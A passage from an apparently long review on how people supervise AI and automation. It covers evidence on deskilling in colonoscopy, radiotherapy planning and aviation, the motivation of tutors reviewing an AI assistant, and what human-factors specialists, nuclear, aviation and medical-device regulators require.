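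With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before they had it. Anyone who compared only the AI days with the non-AI days would have concluded that the software raised detection by three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier trials of this software arose the same way.

Nobody randomised the order of the two periods, though, and the clinics were busier in the second. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, but more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they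 spent looking. The clinic with the highest rate at the start (39.7%) had the largest fall, which would be expected if its rate in the first three months was high by chance. Sánchez also lists seasonal variation as a possible cause.

Even if the software did cause the fall, lost skill does not explain it well, because these doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Reduced attention is a better explanation, since someone used to the software's help may look less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. If so, more practice would not help much.

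Two other studies found no decline. In one of them, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

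| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years.

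Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study were tested after it was taken away. But the Japanese centre also did examinations with and without AI during the same period, and saw no decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Another possibility is that doctors who get used to AI overlook mainly small growths. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

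The Norwegian study can't exclude a sizeable loss either, since its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence inconsistent, which is fair. The Polish result is a good reason for clinics to keep measuring how well their doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI makes them lose their skill.

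### A year of AI in cancer treatment planning

In radiation oncology, which treats cancer with radiation, software can draft the plan for delivering the dose, whereas colonoscopy software only marks spots. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed one radiation planning system through its first year at a North American hospital group. They held interviews, workshops and observation sessions with 42 people, including doctors, physicists and dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans).

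Planning became 15% faster, and the hospital's figures looked excellent. But after a few months, some staff began to worry about their judgement. "My intuition is rusting," said a senior doctor who used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a plan. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become worse at planning without the software. When the researchers had a couple of them make a plan from scratch, it took them longer than it used to.

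The change in habits is fairly well supported, because the researchers watched people work. The evidence of lost skill is weaker, because it consists of self-reports and one informal exercise, with no reported timings from a year earlier and no comparison group. Staff also said the effect was uneven, with veterans still distrusting the software in unusual cases and less experienced colleagues sometimes trusting it even then.

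### Which skills pilots lose

Aviation researchers have tested more directly which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation in steps. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the 16 pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of all this was "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots' performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on.

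Physical skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Long-haul crews also fly only a few times a month, so infrequent flying of any kind may be part of the reason.

For people who supervise AI, mental skills matter more than manual ones. A radiologist has nothing to steer, but she needs to keep track of what the software has been doing. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that supervisors would lose this kind of knowledge. Casner's results suggest that a supervisor who follows the machine's work closely may keep some of her skill without doing the work by hand, but the evidence is a correlation with mind-wandering, which can't prove it.

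### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

Even a skilled supervisor will catch few errors if she no longer sees the point of looking for them. Faas and colleagues provide the closest view of how motivation changes in a real oversight job. For three months, they studied eight tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant alongside their usual teaching and grading on a statistics course. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors attended two workshops and filled in four questionnaires.

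By the standards of the SMART model of good work, the job was autonomous and tolerable, because tutors could choose how to review and the load was manageable. It did badly on stimulation, mastery and contact with other people. Tutors called it boring, tedious and "like a chore", and they brought it up less and less at the weekly meetings. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Even with practice, only one tutor's answers showed a growing sense of mastery between weeks 5 and 9.

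In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose which conversations to review | One of the two most valued; made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | The other favourite; created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Helped, but tutors wanted comments more often |
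| Change in the AI's behaviour | Revised the assistant's instructions to reflect earlier reviews | Helped, but happened only once |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Made corrections more direct, but students couldn't reply |
| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Little needed; one tutor used it to take cases to colleagues |

Mastery then rose for seven of the eight tutors. Tutors praised peer sharing, yet seven of them rated the job as equally or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues think a little contact may have made tutors notice how little they had.

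The tutors still doubted their impact after all six changes. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw. The assistant was updated only once, mainly to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. One tutor noticed the difference, but no continuing effect was visible from week to week.

The tutors also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do, and one noticed having judged the same problem in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue convincingly that a better screen can't solve this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

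The study covered only one course with eight tutors, who had the new interface for about three weeks. The changes were introduced together, so the evidence on each one comes mainly from what tutors said about it. A bad hint in statistics also does far less harm than a missed cancer. Higher stakes might give a radiologist a stronger sense of purpose, or make it harder for her to bear never learning whether she was right. The study did not test whether bored tutors overlooked more of the assistant's mistakes.

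### Work that returns as checking

Many clinicians expect to have a similar job soon. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 German doctors and nurses about AI that could carry out whole chains of tasks, such as scheduling, referrals and discharge paperwork. Several thought they would spend the time it saved checking its work. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse. Another expected never to feel finished, because the system would keep running after the shift ended. Some interviewees also had hopes, mainly of more time with patients.

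These are expectations. The interviewers had explained this kind of AI to the participants beforehand, and most of the answers concerned systems they did not yet use. In radiation oncology, however, staff did not spend the saved time on checking, and some checked less, much as programmers do when an AI agent asks for approval too often. A hospital whose new software saves as much time as the supplier promised should therefore find out whether its staff are still checking.

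### Training people who have never done the work

As Bainbridge warned, the next generation of supervisors may never have done the work by hand. Beginners often learn on routine cases, which are also the easiest to automate. Ehsan and colleagues expect the harm to be mainly to newer dosimetrists, who have not fully learned to plan treatments by hand. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a study by Shen and Tamkin in which novice software engineers worked faster but developed their skills less.

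AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six endoscopists once they were working independently and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With only six doctors, differences in talent could explain that result. The less experienced Norwegian doctors kept no clear benefit after the software was removed. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that the software could be a crutch, hiding a trainee's weaknesses until somebody takes it away.

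Which tasks the software takes over probably matters a great deal. With colonoscopy software, a trainee still examines the whole bowel herself, and the software points out things she may have missed. In the hypothetical screening service, a trainee never sees the images the software has cleared.

The service could give her old images instead. Reading 1,000 of them takes about 17 hours at the guideline pace, and longer for a beginner. The service already knows what happened to those women, so it can tell her straight away whether she was right, which it can't do with new images. She could read the first few hundred without the software's marks. After that she should practise on images the software got wrong, because finding cancers and finding the software's mistakes are different tasks.

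### Keeping skill and interest alive

The most obvious remedy is to schedule some work without the AI. One participant in the radiation-oncology study made at least one plan a week by hand, and a workshop group in the same study proposed monthly drills. A dosimetrist who makes one plan in ten by hand gives up only about a tenth of the time the software saves.

The bigger problem is that a patient may get a worse plan that day. A dosimetrist can avoid this by making her own plan first and comparing it with the software's. Some of her colleagues made a similar idea into a game. Before running the software, they bet a coffee on who could best predict its plan. The game exercises the kind of thinking ahead that Casner's pilots found difficult.

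Working without AI may not be enough to maintain skill, since the Polish doctors did plenty of it and still found fewer adenomas. Somebody also has to measure how well people perform without AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons deliberately practise without AI and have their ability assessed periodically, as in aviation.

Simulators suit emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the job, but the exercise has to resemble the emergency. Investigators of the Air France Flight 447 crash listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. Casner's results suggest that pilots should practise without the map as well as without the autopilot. For the screening service, a useful exercise would be a prepared week of results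 in which the scores from one X-ray machine have drifted.

The case for rotation is weaker when the aim is to preserve skill. Swapping tasks kept absence down among coal miners, but that doesn't show that it keeps radiologists good at reading images. Rotation can also leave each person with too little practice. With the software, the service's six radiologists would each do about 3,300 readings a year instead of 6,700, and adding three colleagues to the rota would reduce that to about 2,200. The service would do better to rotate the same six people between reading, auditing cleared images and teaching, all of which use the same skill.

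To stay motivated, the tutors probably needed to hear about their impact more than they needed another feature on the screen. The lecturer could have told them each month which of their comments had changed the assistant, which had not, and why. Contact with colleagues helped in both field studies. Ehsan and colleagues gave the planning software a log of who had changed a plan, when and why. Clinicians said that seeing their peers overrule the software helped them resist following it blindly. Managers couldn't see the log, which may have encouraged people to be frank in it.

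The evidence for most of these remedies is what participants said about them. If a service can adopt only one, having people judge some cases before they see the AI's answer seems the best choice, because it provides both practice and feedback.

### Some skills can go

A sceptic might call much of this nostalgia. An administrator in Ehsan's study asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Radiologists no longer need to develop film, and patients are no worse off. If software plans radiation treatment faster and at least as well, a dosimetrist who has become slow at planning by hand may have lost a skill that nobody needs, and the time she would spend practising it could go to patients.

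The sceptic is right about some skills. Ehsan and colleagues propose that organisations keep a list of tasks not to automate, but they offer questions for discussion rather than a rule for choosing. One workable test is to imagine that nobody on the staff has the skill any more, and then ask:

- If the software failed, would someone come to harm before help arrived?
- Would the software's errors get through because nobody could recognise them?
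- Would trainees be unable to learn another skill that is needed for either of those reasons?

If every answer is no, the organisation can stop maintaining the skill. The ability to recognise a bad radiation plan is clearly worth keeping, because the answer to the second question is yes. Speed at planning by hand matters only if the hospital would have to keep treating patients through a long breakdown, and a backup system or a few well-practised people might cover that. Skill at reading ordinary mammograms is worth keeping because trainees have to learn what normal looks like, and because radiologists must read everything whenever the service suspends automatic clearing. The answers will change as the software improves, so somebody has to go through the questions again every year or two.

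Some people want to keep a task because it gives their work meaning. That can be a good reason, especially for an employer who has trouble keeping staff, but it is separate from safety. In practice, people mix the two reasons. One doctor in Ehsan's study did a weekly session of manual work that was recorded as quality assurance for the AI, but said its real purpose was to maintain those manual skills.

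### What longer studies would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. Researchers would need to time the examinations and count small and large growths separately. They would also need to test the doctors without AI during the AI period and again some months later, to tell a temporary lapse from a lasting loss of skill. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, they would need about 820 examinations in each condition, and more if AI affects some doctors much more than others. The experienced doctors in Norway did over 1,000 in each phase, so a trial of this size is feasible. But a lasting loss would carry over from one period to the next, so a trial designed to detect it should assign doctors to separate groups for a year or more.

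To study motivation, researchers could assign whole teams of supervisors to different versions of the job for at least a year. For example, some teams could get monthly reports on what their corrections had changed, while others got none. The researchers would plant errors to measure detection, ask supervisors about boredom, and record who left. If boredom rose while detection held steady, the safety argument for the third view would be much weaker, but the concern for the supervisors themselves would remain.

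The study of trainees would take longest. Some would learn with AI from the first day, while others would start using it after a year, and researchers would follow both groups into independent practice. The final test should include cases that the software gets wrong, because catching those errors will be a large part of the trainees' job.

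## What human-factors researchers should do, and when

Hospitals have to decide how people will supervise their software long before studies like these finish. Human-factors researchers are the obvious specialists to advise them, but they differ on how much power they should have. Some want to share the decision about what to automate, while others want to judge the finished system and be able to block it. Others want to write the rules or work with AI developers as research partners.

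### Designer, assessor, rule-writer or research partner

*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (Sujan et al., 2021), a white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, calls for the field to be involved in design. It asks developers, buyers, regulators and research funders to consider from the outset how people will work with the AI. It lists issues to examine, including workload, situation awareness, automation bias, training and whether the software will take staff away from patients. A researcher in this role would help choose the screening service's cut-off score, rather than only comment on the display after someone else had set the score.

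People find it hard to fail their own designs, which is an argument for an independent assessor. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body with over 3,000 members, leans this way in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. It wants AI that operates without a person to be certified and proven at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people. Where a person supervises AI in safety-critical work, developers would have to show in realistic tests that the supervisor can detect its failures and take over in time, even when inattentive or busy with something else. Green's institutional oversight, from the fourth view, would also keep a system out of use until the supervision passes a test.

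The society's statement is also an attempt to write rules, and it shows one risk of doing so. One of its eleven recommendations is that AI should explain each recommendation or action to its user, and the UK white paper also suggests explanation and training as guards against automation bias. But in the experiments described earlier, neither explanations nor training was enough to protect doctors from bad advice. A developer could therefore comply with a rule requiring explanations without reducing errors. It would be better to require a result, such as supervisors catching a set share of planted errors, and let developers work out how to achieve it.

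In a 2023 article, Paul Salmon and nine other researchers considered a much more advanced kind of AI, artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most kinds of task. They found little evidence that human factors was influencing its development, and proposed working with developers throughout a system's life. Researchers who do this can see a system before its release, which outside critics usually can't, but they depend on the developer for access and perhaps for permission to publish.

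One researcher can't take all these roles on the same project. If she helped the managers choose the cut-off, someone else should decide whether the result is safe enough to launch.

### Do lessons from autopilots apply to AI that learns and talks?

Each of these roles depends on the researchers knowing something useful about AI. The society bases its advice on 40 years of research on automation and AI, most of which predates conversational systems. Pilots can learn how a conventional autopilot fails because it follows fixed rules, but an AI system may behave differently after an update, produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, or be used for a task that nobody analysed when the hospital bought it.

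*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts part of this objection. Its four lessons from aviation cover the problems that Bainbridge described and the danger of trusting machines too much. It argues that designers also need new priorities, because AI is more complex and changeable than older automation and can produce plausible falsehoods.

The human weaknesses behind those lessons seem to carry over to supervising AI. Doctors followed wrong advice from a language model, and programmers missed silent defects in code written by an AI agent. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect the familiar problems to become more pronounced in highly automated reactors, where operators will have few physical cues such as sound or vibration.

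Specific numbers are much less likely to carry over to AI supervision. Mackworth's half-hour figure comes from people watching a clock hand, and the 70% limit on busy time comes partly from people redirecting simulated missiles. Even for conventional automation, researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect holds for nuclear crews. A designer should treat these numbers as first guesses to test on the actual job.

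Methods that start from a complete list of tasks are the hardest to transfer to AI. They can work when the AI has a narrow purpose, as *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) showed with a hypothetical insulin pump that learns each patient's needs. But a doctor can ask a general chatbot almost anything, so nobody can list the tasks in advance. The researcher would have to sample what doctors ask and revise the analysis as their habits change.

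Researchers who borrow from aviation may also adopt a doubtful idea about who is to blame for errors. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* compares the user to a captain, who directs the co-pilot and is accountable for the flight. But the society wants developers to be liable for their systems' performance, because users often can't tell when AI has reached its limits. The society's position fits the evidence better for the screening service, because a captain can question her co-pilot and watch what he does, but the radiologist never sees most of the images the software has cleared.

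### The work in sequence

A human-factors programme is a series of steps, each informing a decision that people would otherwise make without human-factors input. The table applies these steps in order to the hypothetical screening service.

| Step | What it produces | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the present work | A record of what staff really do, with timings | Whether to buy software, and for which problem |
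| Analyse the tasks | A list of tasks, possible errors and their consequences | What the contract requires of the software |
| Propose an allocation | A written division of the work, with the rejected alternatives | The cut-off score, and who can hold letters or suspend clearing |
| Predict workload and staffing | Reading hours for ordinary days and bad ones | How many radiologists to keep |
| Build a prototype | A mock-up of the screen, the warnings and the list of letters | What appears, when, and to whom |
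| Test with real users and planted failures | Detection rates, compared with a pass mark set beforehand | Whether to go live |
| Monitor after launch | Monthly figures with fixed limits | Whether to suspend, change or retest the system |

Observation comes first because written procedures leave out much of what keeps a service running. In their insulin-pump project, Sujan and colleagues mapped the existing work with an anaesthetist, an intensive-care nurse and a pharmacist, and interviewed ten more clinicians. They found that nurses sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had prescribed it, then chased the doctor for the prescription. This broke the protocol but helped the unit cope. Requiring an electronic prescription before the pump could start would have pushed nurses into another workaround. The team instead imagined a pump that nurses could override and that would then remind the doctor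 to complete the order.

At the screening service, a researcher might find that women wait for their results mainly because the recall meeting is only once a week. Software that saves reading time would then do little to shorten the wait, and managers might prefer to spend the money on a second weekly meeting.

In **task analysis**, researchers break the work into smaller and smaller tasks, then identify what could go wrong with each. For example, a radiologist holding a letter might select the wrong woman or act just after six. She might also hold the right letter and go home, with nobody assigned to look at it. A better screen could prevent the wrong selection, but only a change to the rota would get someone to look at the letter. Researchers can use coactive design or cognitive work analysis, from the second view, for both this step and the **allocation**.

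**Workload prediction** can overturn the business case. The service expects to save 333 reading hours a year by clearing half its images, assuming every reading takes a minute. Suppose the researcher timed the radiologists and found that higher-scoring images took 90 seconds and lower-scoring ones 30. The average would still be a minute, but clearing the lower half would save only 167 hours. The monthly meetings and the 1,000 sample readings would use about 80 of those hours. If the managers had already promised 333 hours to other clinics, they would have to break that promise or drop the checks.

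A prototype can be a few sheets of paper. Sujan and colleagues ask when an automatic system should hand a problem to a person, who that person should be, what information they should get and how it should reach them. Staff could use a paper mock-up to test answers to these questions by acting out a Friday afternoon when one clinic's scores begin to drift. If the warning goes to a radiologist who has already left, researchers can change the mock-up in minutes, whereas changing the finished software may require a new contract.

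The test should use the service's own radiologists on ordinary working days, including one when the team is short-staffed. The researcher could add old images of cancers that the software had failed to mark, and simulate a fault at one clinic. The pass mark should be higher than the detection rate the service requires. If the service requires radiologists to catch at least 70% of the unmarked cancers and they catch 72 out of 100, the true rate could be as low as about 63%. They would need to catch about 80 before the service could be reasonably confident that the true rate is above 70%.

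**Monitoring** means repeating the planted-error test on a smaller scale and tracking figures such as the share of images cleared from each X-ray machine. It has to start on the first day because the service needs a baseline before it can notice a change.

Few hospitals could staff such a programme themselves, since the UK had only a little over 500 chartered specialists for all industries in 2021. Hospitals that buy the same software could share one team for the task analysis and the main test, and do their own observation. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU aviation project, offers a simpler method. It guides teams without specialist knowledge through modelling the present work, dividing the tasks, and checking the proposed design for risks. The project hoped to achieve "80% of the results for 20% of the cost", a goal borrowed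 from the Pareto principle rather than a measured result.

### What a binding role looks like: nuclear power

In American nuclear power, the sequence is part of getting a licence. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulations began to require control rooms that reflect state-of-the-art human-factors principles. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use the agency's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to review whether a plant's developer has met this requirement. The document's force comes from the regulations and the NRC's power over the licence, since it is not legally binding in itself.

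NUREG-0711 has twelve elements, starting with programme management and a review of problems at earlier plants. The rest are similar to the steps for the screening service, but also cover procedures, training and the actions most important to safety. The programme should run at least from the start of design until the end of the plant's start-up tests, and a separate scheme should monitor performance after that. A developer can also submit its methods before doing the work, so that the regulator can object while changes are still fairly easy.

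Several of the review criteria would transfer well to a hospital:

- The human-factors team should have authority to hold up the delivery, installation or use of items such as control-room displays until someone has resolved a problem.
- The people who run the final validation should never have worked on the design, though they may work for the same organisation.
- Test participants should resemble the real operators. The developer should not use its own designers, people from earlier tests, or crews chosen because they perform well.
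- The tests should cover minimum staffing and the change of shift, as well as normal conditions.
- If the design fails a pass-or-fail measure, the developer should resolve the problem before accepting the design.

For the screening service, this would mean that the radiologist who championed the software could not be a test reader, and that the managers could not launch it first and promise to fix the supervision later.

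The full process would be too much work for every piece of hospital software, and the nuclear regulator has moved away from reviewing every plant in equal depth. Part 53, its new rule for advanced reactors, completed in 2026, extends the human-factors requirement to every place where people's work supports safety or emergency functions. But according to Morrow and Hughes Green, the depth of review now depends on how novel the design is and how much its safety relies on people. The second criterion separates plants that can make themselves safe without their operators from plants that need operators to act. It would also put the screening service, which can stop and send everything to human readers, under lighter review than software that controls a patient's breathing.

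Although human-factors work is a legal requirement, many nuclear engineering organisations still find it very difficult to integrate human factors in practice, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

### Aviation and medical devices

European aviation has detailed guidance on AI but is still turning it into rules. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, including human factors, partly in response to the AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was supposed to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June the agency also published a proposed third issue of its main guidance paper, which extends the guidance from AI that assists or cooperates with people to operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).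 Comments closed in August.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) stated that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and that they hold early, non-binding technical talks with applicants to avoid late surprises on either side. These talks give human-factors specialists a chance to influence the design, but they are weaker than the nuclear arrangement because an applicant can ignore an objection raised in them. The applicant may still have to deal with that objection when it applies for approval.

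The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concentrates on what a manufacturer submits before it sells or changes a device. New guidance took effect on 1 August 2026. As Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, explain, it sorts submissions into three categories:

1. If a change to an existing device doesn't affect the user interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling, the manufacturer sends a short summary.
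2. If something on that list changes but no critical task is affected, or if there is another good reason not to test, the manufacturer explains why it is sending no test data.
3. Otherwise it sends a full report, including tests of the final design with users.

A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if someone does it wrong or skips it. The categories make sense for most equipment. For example, a larger reservoir in an implanted pump doesn't need the same testing as a new touchscreen for programming the pump.

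These categories fit AI less well. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer changes the algorithm in software that detects growths in the digestive tract but leaves the screen alone. The change falls into the first category, so it needs no new human-factors test data. But a new algorithm can change a supervisor's job even if the screen stays the same. If the new version marks twice as many spots, doctors may start to dismiss marks. If it misses fewer growths but different ones, what doctors have learned about its weaknesses is out of date. The FDA separately considers how well the device performs, but the software's accuracy alone doesn't show how doctors will respond to it.

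It would be better to retrain supervisors when the software's behaviour changes in a way they could notice or need to know about than after every update, as the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society would require. Training for every bug fix would be excessive, and staff would soon ignore it. For instance, a supplier could run each new version of the screening software on the same 10,000 old examinations. If the share it cleared changed by more than two percentage points, or it missed different kinds of cancer, the service would repeat the user test before switching.

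The FDA has also drafted guidance on AI-enabled devices. Henry and Forton (2026), of the consultancy Emergo, describe the guidance's human-factors advice as fairly extensive, but Emergo was still calling the guidance a draft in June 2026.

### Does early involvement improve outcomes?

Human-factors researchers have strong reason to start early, because once a hospital has signed a contract and reassigned its radiologists, they can do little except write warnings. SafeTeam similarly argues that for aircraft, a redesign after the main design phase may come too late or cost too much.

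There is less evidence that early involvement makes the finished system safer. The best-documented case in the UK white paper shows the consequences of finding problems late. Google Health had developed software that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists. Google's researchers observed its use when clinics in Thailand adopted it. The lighting varied between clinics, and the software rejected many photographs that human readers could interpret. Staff repeatedly retook pictures, slow internet connections caused backlogs, and some patients got unnecessary referrals.

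A few days of observation beforehand would probably have revealed the lighting and the slow internet. But this is a single case with no comparison, and Google's researchers deserve credit for looking at all, since most developers had published only accuracy figures. The insulin-pump project, by contrast, identified conflicts with nurses' work before anyone had built the pump. This shows that early analysis can find plausible problems, but nobody knows whether the resulting pump would have harmed fewer patients.

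Nuclear power has the longest experience with a required programme, but there is no similar group of new plants without one for comparison. Comparing projects across industries wouldn't show whether early involvement improves results either, because companies that involve human-factors researchers early may also be better managed in other ways. The argument for early involvement is therefore mainly about cost. Observation and a paper prototype are cheap, and the findings can still change decisions that will soon be expensive to reverse.

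### What weakens the role

Many researchers will join only after the software has been built, because hospitals usually buy finished products. They can still influence the cut-off score, the rota, the monitoring and what each person has the authority to do, which together determine most of the supervisor's job. But they can't do much if the software has no way to hold back a letter. Hospitals could avoid this problem by having a researcher help write the requirements before inviting suppliers to bid.

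Dependence on an employer is harder to fix. The nuclear criteria allow the independent testers to work for the same company as the designers, so the same chief executive may control both teams' budgets. The external regulator provides some protection in the nuclear industry, but a hospital's researcher may have none. The UK white paper noted in 2021 that developers usually evaluated their own healthcare AI and that independent evaluation was the exception. It cites a widely used sepsis-prediction program that was much less accurate when outsiders tested it. A hospital could at least publish the test plan and pass mark in advance and let the researcher report directly to its patient-safety committee, so that a manager could not overrule her without others knowing.

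Researchers who study supervision also need access to the model, though not to its internal parameters. They must be able to run old images through the software, see the score for every examination, plant errors safely and learn about updates before they arrive. EASA advises authorities to ask early what documents, audit access and test evidence they will need. A hospital should ask for the same things in its contract, because it loses most of its bargaining power once it has signed.

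Finally, human-factors researchers do not represent the workers. A researcher may interview every radiologist and still recommend a job that none of them wants. NUREG-0711 calls for plant staff to help set the requirements for modifications and evaluate the results, partly because they know how the plant behaves. Workers also have their own interests in matters such as shift lengths, surveillance and who takes the blame for a missed cancer, and they should have a vote or a negotiated agreement on these, as the composite coal miners did.

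Workers' preferences should not decide every design question, since people can dislike the designs that help them most. If radiologists dislike having to judge an image before they see the software's marks, but catch many more errors that way, the service should keep the rule and look for other ways to make the work bearable.

### Testing the roles against each other

Researchers could compare these roles in a trial. A national screening programme could take hospitals that are about to introduce the same software and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would introduce it in the usual way. Another would have a human-factors researcher in the design team from the start, a third would have an outside assessor who could block the launch, and the last would have both. After six months, a separate team would plant the same 50 errors in each hospital's work and count how many the supervisors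 caught.

Because hospitals differ, the trial would need more errors than if every supervisor's results were independent. If hospitals differ moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), about 11 in each group, or 44 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%. The trial should also count mistaken objections, costs and delays, because an assessor who blocks good software does harm too. To check the assessor's decisions, a hospital whose software was blocked could still run it and record its results without acting on them.

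A cheaper study would test whether human-factors researchers' expertise is worth paying for. Before a launch, human-factors researchers, radiologists and software engineers who knew the same plans would separately list the problems they expected. A year later, someone who didn't know which group had written which list would compare all three with what had happened, counting both right and wrong predictions. If the radiologists predicted problems as well as the human-factors researchers did, hospitals would have little reason to give a specialist a say in the design decision. Repeating the study with older automation and with conversational AI would also show how well the field's knowledge transfers.

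Regulators could test the rule that some algorithm updates need only a summary by requiring a full user test for a random sample of them. If these tests rarely found a new problem, the exemption would be justified. For research partners, the most useful figures would be developers' counts of how many problems the partners reported before each release and how many the developer fixed before it.
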